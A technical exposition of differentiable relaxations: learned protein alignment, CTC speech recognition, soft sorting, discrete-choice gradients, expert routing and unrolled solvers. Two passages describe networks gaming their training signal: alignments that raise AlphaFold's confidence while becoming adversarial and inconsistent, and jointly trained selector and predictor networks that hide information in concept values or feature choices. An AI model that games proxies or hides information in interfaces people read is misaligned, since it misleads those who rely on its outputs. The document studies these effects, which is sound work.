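A protein is a chain of amino acids, and related proteins in different species differ by substitutions, insertions and deletions. A multiple sequence alignment arranges related proteins in rows, with gaps so that each column holds corresponding positions. The Smith–Waterman algorithm aligns two sequences by maximizing the sum of match scores for the paired amino acids minus penalties for gaps. The match scores normally come from a fixed table such as BLOSUM, which records how readily one amino acid replaces another. These scores do not depend on context.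 Serine, for example, is small and mixes well with water, but its position in the protein determines which of these properties matters for a substitution.

Petti and colleagues replaced the table with a small convolutional network. The network turns each position and its neighbours into a vector of 512 numbers, and the match score of two positions is the dot product of their vectors. A smooth version of Smith–Waterman then aligns every sequence to one reference sequence, the query. Training changes only the match scores, so the output is always a weighted average of valid alignments.

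The first experiment used a method named SMURF, in which the next module predicted contacts, the pairs of positions that touch in the folded protein. This module was a Markov random field, a statistical model with one set of parameters for each position and another for each pair of positions. A mutation at one position in a contact often accompanies a mutation at the other, so large pair parameters indicate a contact.

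Training had two phases. The first adjusted only the alignment, pulling each aligned sequence towards the average of the whole family. The second hid random amino acids and trained both modules together to predict them. Petti and colleagues compared the result with the same kind of contact model on a fixed alignment from HHblits, a conventional program.

Across 193 protein families, the median gain was 0.007 in the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the most confident contact predictions. For families with at most 128 sequences it was 0.002, and for 17 RNA families it was 0.02, even though the settings had been tuned on proteins. These gains are small, but the alignments remained sensible. Petti and colleagues checked this by using BLOSUM to score how each pair of sequences in an alignment was matched. By this measure, the trained alignments were more consistent than those from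 HHblits, and families whose consistency improved more tended slightly to gain more in contact prediction.

### The same module trained on AlphaFold's confidence

In the second experiment, Petti and colleagues connected the alignment module to AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and a multiple sequence alignment. AlphaFold also estimates how accurate its prediction is. They trained the alignment module to raise this estimate, without changing AlphaFold.

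They chose four targets from CASP14, a blind test of structure prediction, because AlphaFold's results on these were especially sensitive to the alignment. They ran the training 180 times per target with different settings and kept the alignment that gave the highest confidence in AlphaFold's prediction. Compared with a conventional alignment of the same sequences by the program MMseqs2, the trained alignment increased confidence for all four targets but improved the predicted structure for only three.

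The alignments were poor. A motif that is nearly identical across the family, and that MMseqs2 had lined up correctly, was scattered over different columns. Some pairs of almost identical sequences had completely different alignments to the query. The BLOSUM scores of the sequence pairs were much lower than in the MMseqs2 alignments, the opposite of the result with SMURF. Petti and colleagues call the alignments self-inconsistent and suggest that they may be adversarial, comparing them to images that a classifier confidently assigns to a category although people see nothing of the kind in them.

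One possible explanation is that AlphaFold relies on only some of the sequences, and scrambling the others stops them from interfering with the prediction. To test this, Petti and colleagues deleted the sequences most distantly related to the query. The table gives the error of the predicted structure as the typical distance, in ångströms, between its atoms and the corresponding atoms in the true structure.

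| Target | MMseqs2 alignment | MMseqs2, distant sequences deleted | Trained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1039-D1 | 7.62 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| T1064-D1 | 3.46 | 12.11 | 1.47 |
| T1070-D1 | 9.91 | 4.51 | 2.75 |

For T1039-D1, deleting everything except the query and its closest relative worked almost as well as training. The explanation also partly fits T1070-D1, but it fails for T1064-D1. There, the deletion removed only two sequences, both almost certainly unrelated to the query, but the error more than tripled. With the trained alignment, the same deletion raised the error only from 1.47 to 2.48. Nobody has established what AlphaFold gains from the scrambled alignments.

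The two experiments probably gave different results because the next module uses the alignment differently in each. The contact model predicts a hidden amino acid from its column and from the amino acids in other columns. If corresponding positions are scattered across columns, these predictions get worse and the loss rises, so the model can hardly do well without a sensible alignment. AlphaFold is a much more flexible network, and its confidence can evidently rise without one. But the comparison is partly confounded, because SMURF's good alignments are partly due to its first phase, which trained directly for consistent columns. Skipping that phase made contact prediction worse.

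In both experiments, Smith–Waterman favoured the alignments with the highest scores, as its designers intended. But this does not ensure that a high score still means that two positions correspond. When AlphaFold's confidence was the only target, a high score came to mean that pairing the two positions made AlphaFold more confident.

Petti and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for self-inconsistent alignments to the loss, which might produce more reasonable alignments and still improve the structures. They did not test this. The idea resembles adding odometer readings to the loss of the travel-time predictor, since it checks the interface as well as the final result. It is a weaker check than the odometer readings because alignments can be consistent but wrong. If every sequence except the query were shifted by one position, the shifted sequences would still agree with one another.

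### Spikes in speech recognition

Researchers were already training neural networks through a sum over alignments in the 1990s. A popular form in speech recognition is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006. The network divides a recording into short frames, and for each frame it outputs a probability for every label, such as a letter or a speech sound, and for an extra symbol called the blank. The system produces the text by merging repeated labels and then removing the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, both "aa-b" and "-a-b" become "ab". The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the frame sequences that reduce to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this sum.

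This is the cheque reader's forward criterion, with the negative logarithms of the probabilities as penalties. The collapse problem does not arise, because the probabilities in each frame sum to one. But the loss depends only on the order of the labels, so a label does not have to appear at the same time as its sound. Trained networks output the blank almost all the time and each label as a spike of one or two frames.

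Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?*, trace the spikes to the fact that blanks outnumber labels across the sequences CTC allows. If a five-frame recording is transcribed as the single label a, the label must occupy an unbroken run of frames, with blanks in any remaining frames. There are 15 such sequences, containing 40 blanks and 35 a's in total. With 100 frames, the blank's share rises to 66%.

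An untrained network that gives every symbol the same probability also gives all these sequences the same probability, so the first gradient step raises the blank's probability regardless of the recording. Sequences with many blanks then become more probable and carry more weight in the next step, which raises the blank's probability further. In the five-frame case, if a model has no audio input and learns only one fixed probability per symbol, the blank's probability rises from 50% to 72%, although blanks make up only 53% of the symbols in the 15 sequences.

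This can prevent a network from learning even a trivial task. Zeyer and colleagues constructed a recording of 16 frames in which each frame's input shows whether it belongs to the label or to the blank. A one-layer network that looks at each frame separately could label these frames without errors and with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. They proved that gradient descent from equal probabilities instead leads to a network that outputs the blank everywhere and gets every answer wrong. This kind of network also can't produce a single spike, because the eight label frames are identical and it must give them all the same output. A network with memory can produce one. The one they tested learned its task perfectly, and spikes appeared once the recording was long relative to its text.

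Their remedy is to divide each label's probability by its prior, the average probability that the network gives that label over the whole recording. This cancels the blank's advantage, and on the 16-frame task the same one-layer network then finds the correct timing and makes no errors. The prior has to be calculated from the network's outputs. If it were a separate module with its own parameters, joint training could lower the loss by making the prior of the most common label as small as possible. The module would then give the blank a low prior even though it is the most frequent symbol, and the spikes would get worse.

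*Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the spikes as harmless for recognition but a possible source of problems when a smaller network learns to imitate the frame-by-frame outputs of a larger one. They also cause problems when someone uses the network to find when a word was spoken. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) examined 11,025 words in clean recordings with boundaries marked by people. In the median word, the best alignment from a CTC model assigned the blank to 67% of the frames. *CTC-TTS* (2026), a speech synthesis system, uses CTC alignments only to group sounds into words, not to find exact boundaries.

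The effect has been measured in pronunciation scoring, which language-learning software uses to find mispronounced sounds. The standard method averages the logarithm of the network's probability for a sound over the frames where that sound should occur, and usually a separate alignment program locates those frames. If the network outputs the sound in one frame and the blank in the rest, the average is low even for perfect pronunciation. If that one frame falls outside the located stretch, the score has little to do with the sound.

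In *Segmentation-Free Goodness of Pronunciation*, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested two alternatives on recordings of children reading aloud. One uses the network's own alignment to choose the frames, so that the score covers the spike wherever it falls. The other compares the probability of the whole utterance as written with its probability when any sound, or none, may replace the one in question. It sums over all alignments in both cases, so it doesn't need to choose frames. The table shows how well each method separated correct from incorrect sounds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

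| Training of the network | Average blank probability | Separate alignment | Network's own alignment | All alignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame, with given timing | 42% | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.870 |
| CTC | 89% | 0.824 | 0.909 | 0.914 |
| CTC, labels spaced evenly in time | 89% | 0.580 | 0.884 | 0.896 |

With the standard method, the network trained on given timing does best, as expected. The evenly spaced variant is barely better than chance, probably because many of its spikes fall in the wrong stretch of audio. Its score rises from 0.580 to 0.884, without retraining, when the method looks for the spikes where they actually occur, so the information was present but mistimed. The ordinary CTC network, which also recognizes sounds most accurately of the three, overtakes the frame-by-frame network once the scoring no longer relies on outside timing.

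## Smooth versions of sorting, ranking and discrete choice

Ranks have no usable gradient, whereas the cost of the best alignment changes with its inputs and so has one almost everywhere, even in the hard version. If three items score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. Raising the last score to 0.95 changes none of the ranks, and raising it past 1.0 swaps the last two items. The derivative of a rank is therefore zero except at ties, where it doesn't exist. A network that produces the scores learns nothing from a loss on the ranks, however wrong the order is. Picking the best item, or the best k items, has the same problem.

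### Soft ranks

An item's rank is one plus the number of items that beat it. Each comparison is a step from 0 to 1, and a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns the step into a slope:

soft rank of item i = 1 + sum over the other items j of σ((sⱼ − sᵢ)/g)

where s are the scores and g is the temperature. At g = 1 the item with score 2.0 loses 0.27 of its comparison with the second item and 0.25 of its comparison with the third, so its soft rank is 1.52.

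| Temperature g | Soft ranks of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 | Effect of the first score on its own rank | Effect of the second score on its own rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52, 2.21, 2.28 | −0.38 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 2.27, 2.73 | −0.0006 | −1.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00 | practically 0 | −0.0045 |
| hard ranks | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |

As the temperature falls, the gradient first concentrates on the close contest and then disappears there too. This is a problem early in training because, if the first item belongs in last place, almost no gradient is left at g = 0.1 to correct that large mistake.

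### Soft permutation matrices

Many losses depend on which item goes in which place. A permutation matrix records this with one row per place and one column per item. Each row and each column contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The methods below replace this matrix with a matrix of fractions, and they differ in which properties of the permutation matrix they preserve.

Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, introduced NeuralSort. It rests on a formula for the item in place i, counting from the largest: this is the item j for which (n + 1 − 2i) × sⱼ − aⱼ is highest, where n is the number of items and aⱼ is the sum of the distances from sⱼ to all the scores. For the middle place the first term vanishes, and the formula picks the score closest to all the others, which is the median. NeuralSort divides these values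 by g and applies a softmax, which exponentiates them and scales each row to sum to one. For the three scores at g = 1 this gives:

| Place | Weight on 2.0 | Weight on 1.0 | Weight on 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Column total | 0.79 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

The columns don't sum to one, so the largest item gets 0.79 of a place and the middle one gets 1.13. But Grover and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, the largest entry in each row marks the correct item at every temperature, so the soft matrix still gives the exact order.

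Sorting by optimal transport, which Cuturi, Teboul and Vert proposed in 2019, has the opposite strengths. It treats sorting as a problem of matching items to places. Each pairing has a score, and the method maximizes the total score plus g times the entropy of the matrix, which measures how spread out the fractions are. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this by exponentiating the pairing scores divided by g, then alternately scaling the rows and the columns to sum to one. In the limit, both sum to one, but Min and Gomes (2026) point out in *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* that a residual error usually remains after any finite number of rounds.

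Correct row and column sums don't guarantee a readable order either. In a matrix with rows (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.10, 0.40, 0.50), every row and column sums to one, but the first item has the largest weight in both first and second place. A separate assignment algorithm then has to find the best valid matching.

Min and Gomes obtain exact sums in another way. Their network starts from a noisy uniform matrix and moves it step by step towards a permutation. Before each step, they subtract the row and column averages from the proposed change, so the sums stay at one for any network weights. But some entries can be negative, and the final answer still needs an assignment algorithm. Their main aim was to handle inputs with several correct orders. If two items are interchangeable, Sinkhorn's algorithm gives 0.5 everywhere, which is neither order. Their method ends at one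 order or the other depending on the starting noise, and in their tests it found the valid orders in roughly the right proportions.

### Projection and sorting networks

In 2020 Mathieu Blondel and three colleagues published another method, soft ranking, which works on the ranks directly. The six possible rankings of three items, from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1), are the corners of a hexagon in three-dimensional space. The corresponding shape for n items is called the permutahedron. Soft ranking divides the negated scores by g and takes the nearest point in this shape. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 give soft ranks of (1.3, 2.3, 2.4) at g = 1 and (1, 2.25, 2.75) at g = 0.2. At g = 0.1 the soft ranks reach the corner (1, 2, 3), and for smaller g the gradient is exactly zero.

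The projection takes about n log n steps, like an ordinary sort. A similar projection gives soft sorted values, which *Dist Loss* (2024) uses to train regression models on rare cases. However, Paulus and colleagues note that the fast version doesn't produce a soft permutation matrix.

Sorting networks are a classical family of algorithms from the 1950s and are not neural networks. They sort by a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap operations, each of which puts two numbers in order. Because the sequence doesn't depend on the data, only the swap needs smoothing:

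soft minimum of a and b = a × f(b − a) + b × f(a − b)

where f is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. The soft maximum exchanges the two weights. (Unlike the soft minimum used for paths and alignments, this one is a weighted average, so it never lies outside its inputs.) Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonic Differentiable Sorting Networks*, showed that the resulting matrix has rows and columns that sum to one for any scores. Each swap has this property, and multiplying such matrices preserves it. It is a guarantee by construction that needs no iteration to converge.

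The numbers that pass through the network are less well preserved. With the logistic sigmoid at temperature 1, a soft swap turns 0.9 and 1.0 into 0.9475 and 0.9525. The order is right, but the difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.005. Kim, Yoon and Cho (2023), in *Generalized Neural Sorting Networks with Error-Free Differentiable Swap Functions*, proved that repeated swaps make both numbers converge to their average. A network for 32 items has 32 layers in its simplest form and 15 in a more elaborate one, so the error can accumulate.

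The logistic sigmoid also gives some gradients the wrong sign. The soft minimum of x and 0 should never fall as x rises, but it is 0.27 at x = 1 and 0.14 at x = 3, because the weight on x shrinks faster than x grows. Gradient descent would then lower the output by raising an input. Petersen and colleagues proved that the slope of f must fall off no faster than 1/x² to avoid this. The error of a swap stays bounded if the slope falls off at least that fast. Functions whose slopes fall off at about 1/x² meet both conditions, including one based on the Cauchy distribution. They also derived the function with the smallest error among those that keep the sign right and have a slope of at most 1. Its error per swap is at most 1/16, and a network's total error is at most 1/16 times the number of layers.

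### Gradients for a choice that stays hard

Some programs can't use fractional choices, so their forward computation has to make a discrete one. A simulated person either goes to work or stays at home, and a database returns whole records.

Gumbel-softmax approximates random choice. As with the noisy minimum, adding Gumbel noise to the scores and picking the option with the highest total selects each one with its softmax probability. Replacing the maximum with a softmax at temperature g makes the draw differentiable, and the output becomes a set of positive weights that sum to one. The straight-through version still selects a single option in the forward pass.

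According to *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), a low temperature gives little bias but high variance, and a high temperature does the reverse. With two options at temperature g = 0.01, the gradient is near zero for most draws but can reach 25 when the noisy scores nearly tie. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off for the straight-through version, whereas *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) argues that the straight-through bias does not vanish as the temperature goes to zero.

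Lowering the temperature removes the bias of the straight-through gradient for some losses but not others. Let d be 1 if the first of two options wins and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be d³. The true effect of switching is 1³ − 0³ = 1. At low temperature, the soft version averages the slope of the loss over all values of d from 0 to 1, which also gives 1. The straight-through version uses only the slopes at d = 0 and d = 1, which are 0 and 3 and average 1.5. Its gradient is 50% too large, and lowering the temperature further doesn't help. If the loss is d or d², the two slopes average exactly 1 and the bias vanishes.

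Perturbed optimizers smooth an ordinary sort by averaging its results over noisy scores. The average of several permutation matrices has exact row and column sums for any number of samples, but its variance is a weakness. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) reports a slight improvement over the best hand-designed relaxation for sorting five images, but with 32,768 samples. Sorting five numbers takes almost no computation compared with running the neural network, so using this many samples can be practical.

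Black-box differentiation calls the algorithm only twice. Suppose the algorithm picks the first of the three items, so its output is (1, 0, 0), and the loss has the gradient (1, −1, 0) with respect to that output because the second item was correct. The method subtracts λ times this gradient from the scores and runs the algorithm again. At λ = 1 the scores become 1.0, 2.0 and 0.9, and the new output is (0, 1, 0). The method uses the first output minus the second, divided by λ, as the gradient for the scores. Here that is (1, −1, 0), so gradient descent lowers the first score and raises the second. At λ = 0.1 the choice wouldn't change and the gradient would be zero, so λ plays much the same role as a temperature.

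Petersen compared three of these approaches on a shortest-path task, in which a network takes a map from the game Warcraft as input and estimates the cost of crossing each tile. A smoothed Bellman–Ford algorithm found 95.8% of the paths exactly, compared with 86.6% for black-box differentiation and 80.6% for perturbed optimizers. A network that predicted the path directly reached 40.2%.

| Method for n items | What holds for any scores | Cost | Main weakness |
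|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSort | Rows sum to 1; exact order recoverable | n² | Column sums; wrong-sign gradients |
| Optimal transport | Row and column sums, at convergence | n² per round | Wrong-sign gradients |
| Permutahedron projection | Ranks with the correct total | n log n | No matrix; unbounded error in sorted values |
| Sorting network, logistic | Row and column sums | n² log² n to n³ | Wrong-sign gradients |
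| Sorting network, Cauchy | Row and column sums; correct signs | n² log² n to n³ | Blurring over many layers |
| Perturbed sort | Row and column sums | One sort per sample | Variance |

### Learning to read numbers from their order

Grover and colleagues also devised the standard test. They joined four handwritten digits into one image to show a number from 0000 to 9999. A network sees n such images and gives each a score. The training data contain the correct order but not the numbers. The table shows the percentage of tests on new images in which the whole order was right. The first five rows are from Petersen and colleagues, the next two from Kim and colleagues, and the last from *SymmetricDiffusers* (2024), which learns to undo the shuffling of a deck of cards.

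| Method | n = 5 | n = 9 | n = 15 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutahedron projection | 71.5 | 29.0 | 2.8 | – |
| NeuralSort | 77.7 | 43.4 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Optimal transport | 81.1 | 49.7 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Sorting network, logistic | 77.2 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Sorting network, smallest error | 85.0 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 1.4 |
| The same with hard swaps | 87.2 | 64.8 | 34.7 | 2.1 |
| Hard swaps, images scored jointly | 95.4 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 46.2 |
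| SymmetricDiffusers | 95.5 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 55.1 |

Guessing would succeed once in 120 tries at n = 5, so the networks learned to read from order alone. The measure is also strict. At n = 15, the smallest-error network ordered only 31.8% of the groups perfectly but gave 82.3% of the individual images the right rank.

The table makes the differences between relaxations look more certain than they are. Grover and colleagues reported 83.7% for NeuralSort at n = 5 and 38.6% at n = 15, against 77.7% and 9.7% in the later comparison. By their figures, NeuralSort would beat the smallest-error sorting network at n = 15. *LapSum* (2025), a faster relaxation, uses the higher figures and falls behind NeuralSort at n = 15, with 31.6%. Some of the ranking is therefore probably due to the neural network and training schedule rather than the smoothing method. The comparison between the two kinds of sigmoid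 is sounder, because Petersen and colleagues changed only the swap function and its temperature.

Kim and colleagues gained two or three points by using hard swaps with straight-through gradients and an additional loss term. They gained more by replacing the network that scores each image separately with a transformer that processes all the images together. Even a transformer with soft swaps and fewer parameters than the original network reached 57.3% at n = 15.

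This improvement changes what a score means, because joint scoring can make an image's score depend on the other images in its group. Scores from different groups are then no longer comparable. When a network scores each image separately, the score depends only on that image, although training on order determines only the order of the scores, not their values. Images of 1810 and 2960 could score 0.1 and 7, as long as the numbers between them get scores in between. A few labelled images would be enough to calibrate this scale, but with joint scoring the calibration might not carry over from one group to another.

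At n = 52, *SymmetricDiffusers* still orders 27.4% of the groups perfectly, while both kinds of sorting network fail completely. The paper also includes the task of reassembling a handwritten digit from nine shuffled pieces. Sorting assumes that a single score per item can determine the order, which is true of numbers but not of puzzle pieces. A sorting network solved 5.6% of these puzzles, while Gumbel-Sinkhorn, an optimal-transport method that scores every piece for every place, solved 44.7%. Sorting networks do better on the four-digit images, where Grover and colleagues measured 3.3% for Gumbel-Sinkhorn at n = 5.

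### After the soft module is replaced

The discretization gap can be harmless in the digit task, because an ordinary sort can replace the soft one after training and return a true permutation of whatever scores the network produces. The nearest-neighbour classifier of Grover and colleagues works this way. It labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images, and NeuralSort lets the network learn how to measure similarity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 35.4% when comparing raw pixels and 90.7% with the learned measure. An ordinary classifier of similar design reached 95.1%.

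The gap matters more if a later module uses the sorted values. At g = 1, NeuralSort's first row turns the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 into a "largest value" of 1.59. A module trained on such values would receive 2.0 after the switch to ordinary sorting.

Lowering the temperature during training narrows the gap, but it can also lock in early mistakes. Eisenberg and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Learning Permutation from Structure Without Supervision*, observe that some positions in a puzzle become clear long before others, so no single temperature suits them all. They use a higher temperature for the more uncertain rows and columns, which made training more reliable, particularly on large problems.

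The designer also doesn't fully control the temperature g. Every soft rank depends only on the scores divided by g, so scores of 20, 10 and 9 at g = 1 give the same result as 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 at g = 0.1. A network that can scale its output can therefore set its own degree of softness. Larger scores reduce the loss when the network is usually right, while smaller scores spread the weights and limit the penalty when it is often wrong. Rescaling doesn't change the order, but the size of a score then reflects the network's confidence as well as the item's quality.

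A small gap in accuracy between the soft and discrete versions of a program doesn't prove that the discrete version is good. In a finished differentiable logic gate network, each unit performs one of 16 logical operations, such as AND or OR. During training, each unit uses a weighted mixture of all 16, and the finished network keeps only the one with the largest weight. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reduces the loss of accuracy at this step by adding Gumbel noise to the weights during training. But *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) proves that even the best possible soft network, with arbitrarily concentrated weights, can turn into a discrete network that is clearly worse than the best discrete network available.

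A small weight can matter when a soft choice is made discrete. Suppose a unit gives a weight of 0.99 to an operation that always outputs 0, and 0.01 to one that outputs the correct answer, which is either 0 or 1. The unit then outputs 0 or 0.01, and a later comparison can distinguish the two, so the soft network makes no mistakes. If only the operation with the largest weight is kept, the unit always outputs 0.

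### Messages hidden in a choice

The last example works because a fraction can carry more information than the choice it stands for. Researchers have studied this most closely in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "striped" or "young", and then predict a label from those concepts alone. The concepts are an interface designed for people to read.

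When both parts train jointly and the concept values passed between them are fractional, those values can carry extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team within the concept "young". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines such task leakage as a predicted concept containing more information about the label than the true concept does. The predicted concept can still be accurate, since 0.81 and 0.83 both mean "young", but the difference between the two values can encode something else.

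Like compensation, leakage doesn't show in the accuracy on the final task. One test is to give the label predictor only concepts known to be irrelevant to the label. If the predictor still does well, the concepts must carry information beyond their meaning.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 may not be enough to prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that hard concept models can't leak, but its definition of these models also requires that the concepts be learned independently of the task. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that separate training lowers accuracy because the two parts can't communicate during training.

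The second condition is essential. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examined systems in which a selector picks a few features of an input to explain the prediction, and a predictor sees only those features. All the choices are hard, but because the two networks train together, they can develop a code. With ten classes and at least ten features, the selector can classify the input itself and reveal feature 3 to signal class 3. The predictor then ignores the feature's value, and the supposed explanation has nothing to do with the evidence. *Hide&Seek* (2026) analyses a related code, in which hiding a feature conveys information. If a selector hides a patient's temperature only when it is high, the predictor can learn to treat a missing temperature as a sign of fever.

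A hard choice thus guarantees the form of what crosses the interface but not its meaning.

### Choosing experts in language models

The hard choice that matters most in practice is probably choosing experts in mixture-of-experts language models. A layer in these models contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router scores them for each token (a word or a piece of one). Only the k highest-scoring experts run, so the model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

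A soft selection would defeat this purpose. *Fast LapSum* (2026) gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and sets a common threshold so that the weights sum to exactly k. For scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 with k = 2 and g = 1, the weights are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55, so all three experts would have to run instead of two. *VisionSelector* (2025), which discards less useful parts of an image before a language model processes it, points to the same problem in soft sorting, where the number of active items differs between training and use.

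Most models therefore keep the hard selection and approximate its gradient. The conventional method, as *GRIN* (2024) describes it, treats the selection as a constant and differentiates only the weights of the selected experts. Suppose the three experts' scores are again 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the top two run, and the router scales their weights to sum to one. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27 for any third score below 1.0, so the third expert's score gets no gradient. Yet that expert missed selection by only 0.1 and might have been the best of the three for this token.

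DenseMixer fills this gap with a straight-through gradient. During training it runs every expert and calculates how much each one's output would raise or lower the loss, although the model's answer still uses only the top k. *ProbMoE* (2026) gives the formula. For an expert i that was not selected, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is

pᵢ × (aᵢ − sum over all experts j of pⱼaⱼ)

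where p are the softmax probabilities of all the experts, and a is the effect of one unit of an expert's output on the loss. If the effects in the example are 0.2, 0.5 and −1.0, the third expert would have reduced the loss. Its probability is 0.196 and the weighted average is 0.03, so the derivative is −0.20 and gradient descent raises its score. The cost is that every expert runs for every token during training, which gives up much of the saving there, while the finished model runs as before.

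*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a scientific model with about a trillion parameters, also uses straight-through routing. It selects exactly k experts in the forward pass and sends the gradient through a softmax over all experts, with an adjustable temperature. The gradient is still biased, which *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) notes is true of straight-through methods in general.

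Another line of work draws the experts at random during training, so that less favoured ones sometimes run and their usefulness can be estimated. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) used this idea in a method named SparseMixer, which also had a discretization gap. Its more accurate gradient formula required halving the expert's output during training but not afterwards, and this mismatch seriously hampered training. SparseMixer therefore applies the formula only when the drawn expert is not the top-scoring one, since the finished model always uses the top-scoring expert.

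*Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) goes further and derives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over randomly drawn sets of experts. The estimate needs only one forward run, with one set drawn per layer. The method outperformed those it was compared with across different numbers of experts. However, always taking the top k experts after training is a different rule from drawing them at random, and the two agree only when the router assigns nearly all the probability to one set.

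## Iterative algorithms unrolled into networks, and their convergence

Sorting ends after a known number of operations, but many other algorithms repeat one update until the answer stops changing. Engineers trust these algorithms because of a proof that they converge to a correct answer. The update is often already differentiable, so it can be trained without relaxation.

Unrolling treats a fixed number of an iterative algorithm's updates as the layers of a network and trains their parameters. Other systems run a solver until it converges and use implicit differentiation. An unrolled algorithm can be many times faster than the original, but its convergence guarantee usually depends on the parameter values, so it may no longer hold after training.

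### Sparse recovery and ISTA

The most studied case is sparse recovery. An unknown list of numbers x, most of them zero, has produced the measurements b = Ax, where A is a known matrix and there are fewer measurements than unknowns. Many lists fit the measurements equally well. A popular way to choose a sparse one, the Lasso, minimizes

½ × ‖b − Ax‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in x)

where ‖b − Ax‖² is the squared error and λ sets the strength of the penalty on non-zero entries. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves this by repeating

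new x = soft(x + (1/L) × Aᵀ(b − Ax), λ/L)

The first argument is a gradient step on the squared error, with step size 1/L. Then soft(v, θ) moves every entry of v towards zero by θ, stopping at zero. If L is at least the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which is the steepest curvature of the squared error, ISTA converges to a minimum for any measurements.

ISTA can be slow to converge. In an invented example, A has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the true x is (0, 0, 1), so b is (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) fits b equally well, but its entries sum to 1.4 instead of 1, so it has a larger Lasso penalty than the true x. Starting from zero, with step size 1/L for L = 2 and penalty weight λ = 0.1, the first iteration gives (0.25, 0.35, 0.45) and the second gives (0.24, 0.345, 0.46). The first two entries take 46 iterations to reach zero. The third settles at 0.9 instead of 1 because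 the penalty shrinks it.

### LISTA

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, wanted sparse codes quickly enough for real-time image recognition. They wrote the ISTA update in the form

new x = soft(W₁b + W₂x, θ)

This is ordinary ISTA if W₁ = Aᵀ/L, W₂ = I − AᵀA/L and θ = λ/L, where I is the identity matrix. Learned ISTA, or LISTA, fixes the number of iterations and uses gradient descent to adjust both matrices and the thresholds so that the output is as close as possible to a conventional solver's solution.

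They tested it on small patches of photographs against FISTA, which speeds up ISTA by adding momentum. The table gives the squared distance from the exact solution.

| Unknowns | FISTA, one step | LISTA, one step | LISTA, three steps | LISTA, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 22 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA on problems with 100 unknowns, and 35 on problems with 400. Gregor and LeCun also unrolled coordinate descent and used its codes to classify handwritten digits. The classifier did almost as well with codes from ten trained iterations (2.32% errors) as with exact codes (2.15%), but made 5.24% errors with codes from ten untrained iterations.

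Gregor and LeCun said the network is fast because it has to work only for inputs like those in its training set. They also warned that it might not converge to the right answer if run for more steps than it was trained for.

### Fast on the training problems, divergent on others

A smaller example shows the harm this narrowness can do. For the function ½ax², where a is the curvature, a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. Suppose the training problems have only the curvatures 1 and 4, and a two-layer network learns one step size per layer. The step sizes 1 and 1/4 reduce the training loss to zero. The first step solves the problems with curvature 1 and triples the error on those with curvature 4, which the second step then solves. The classical choice is to set every step size to the inverse of the largest curvature, here 1/4. The table shows the size of the error after two steps,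 relative to the initial error.

| Curvature | Trained steps, 1 and 1/4 | Classical step, 1/4 twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |

At curvature 6, each repetition of the trained pair multiplies the error by 2.5, so the method diverges, while each classical step still halves the error. The trained pair stops converging at curvature 5 and the classical step at 8. A test on new problems with curvatures 1 and 4 would not reveal this difference, because the trained pair solves all of them exactly.

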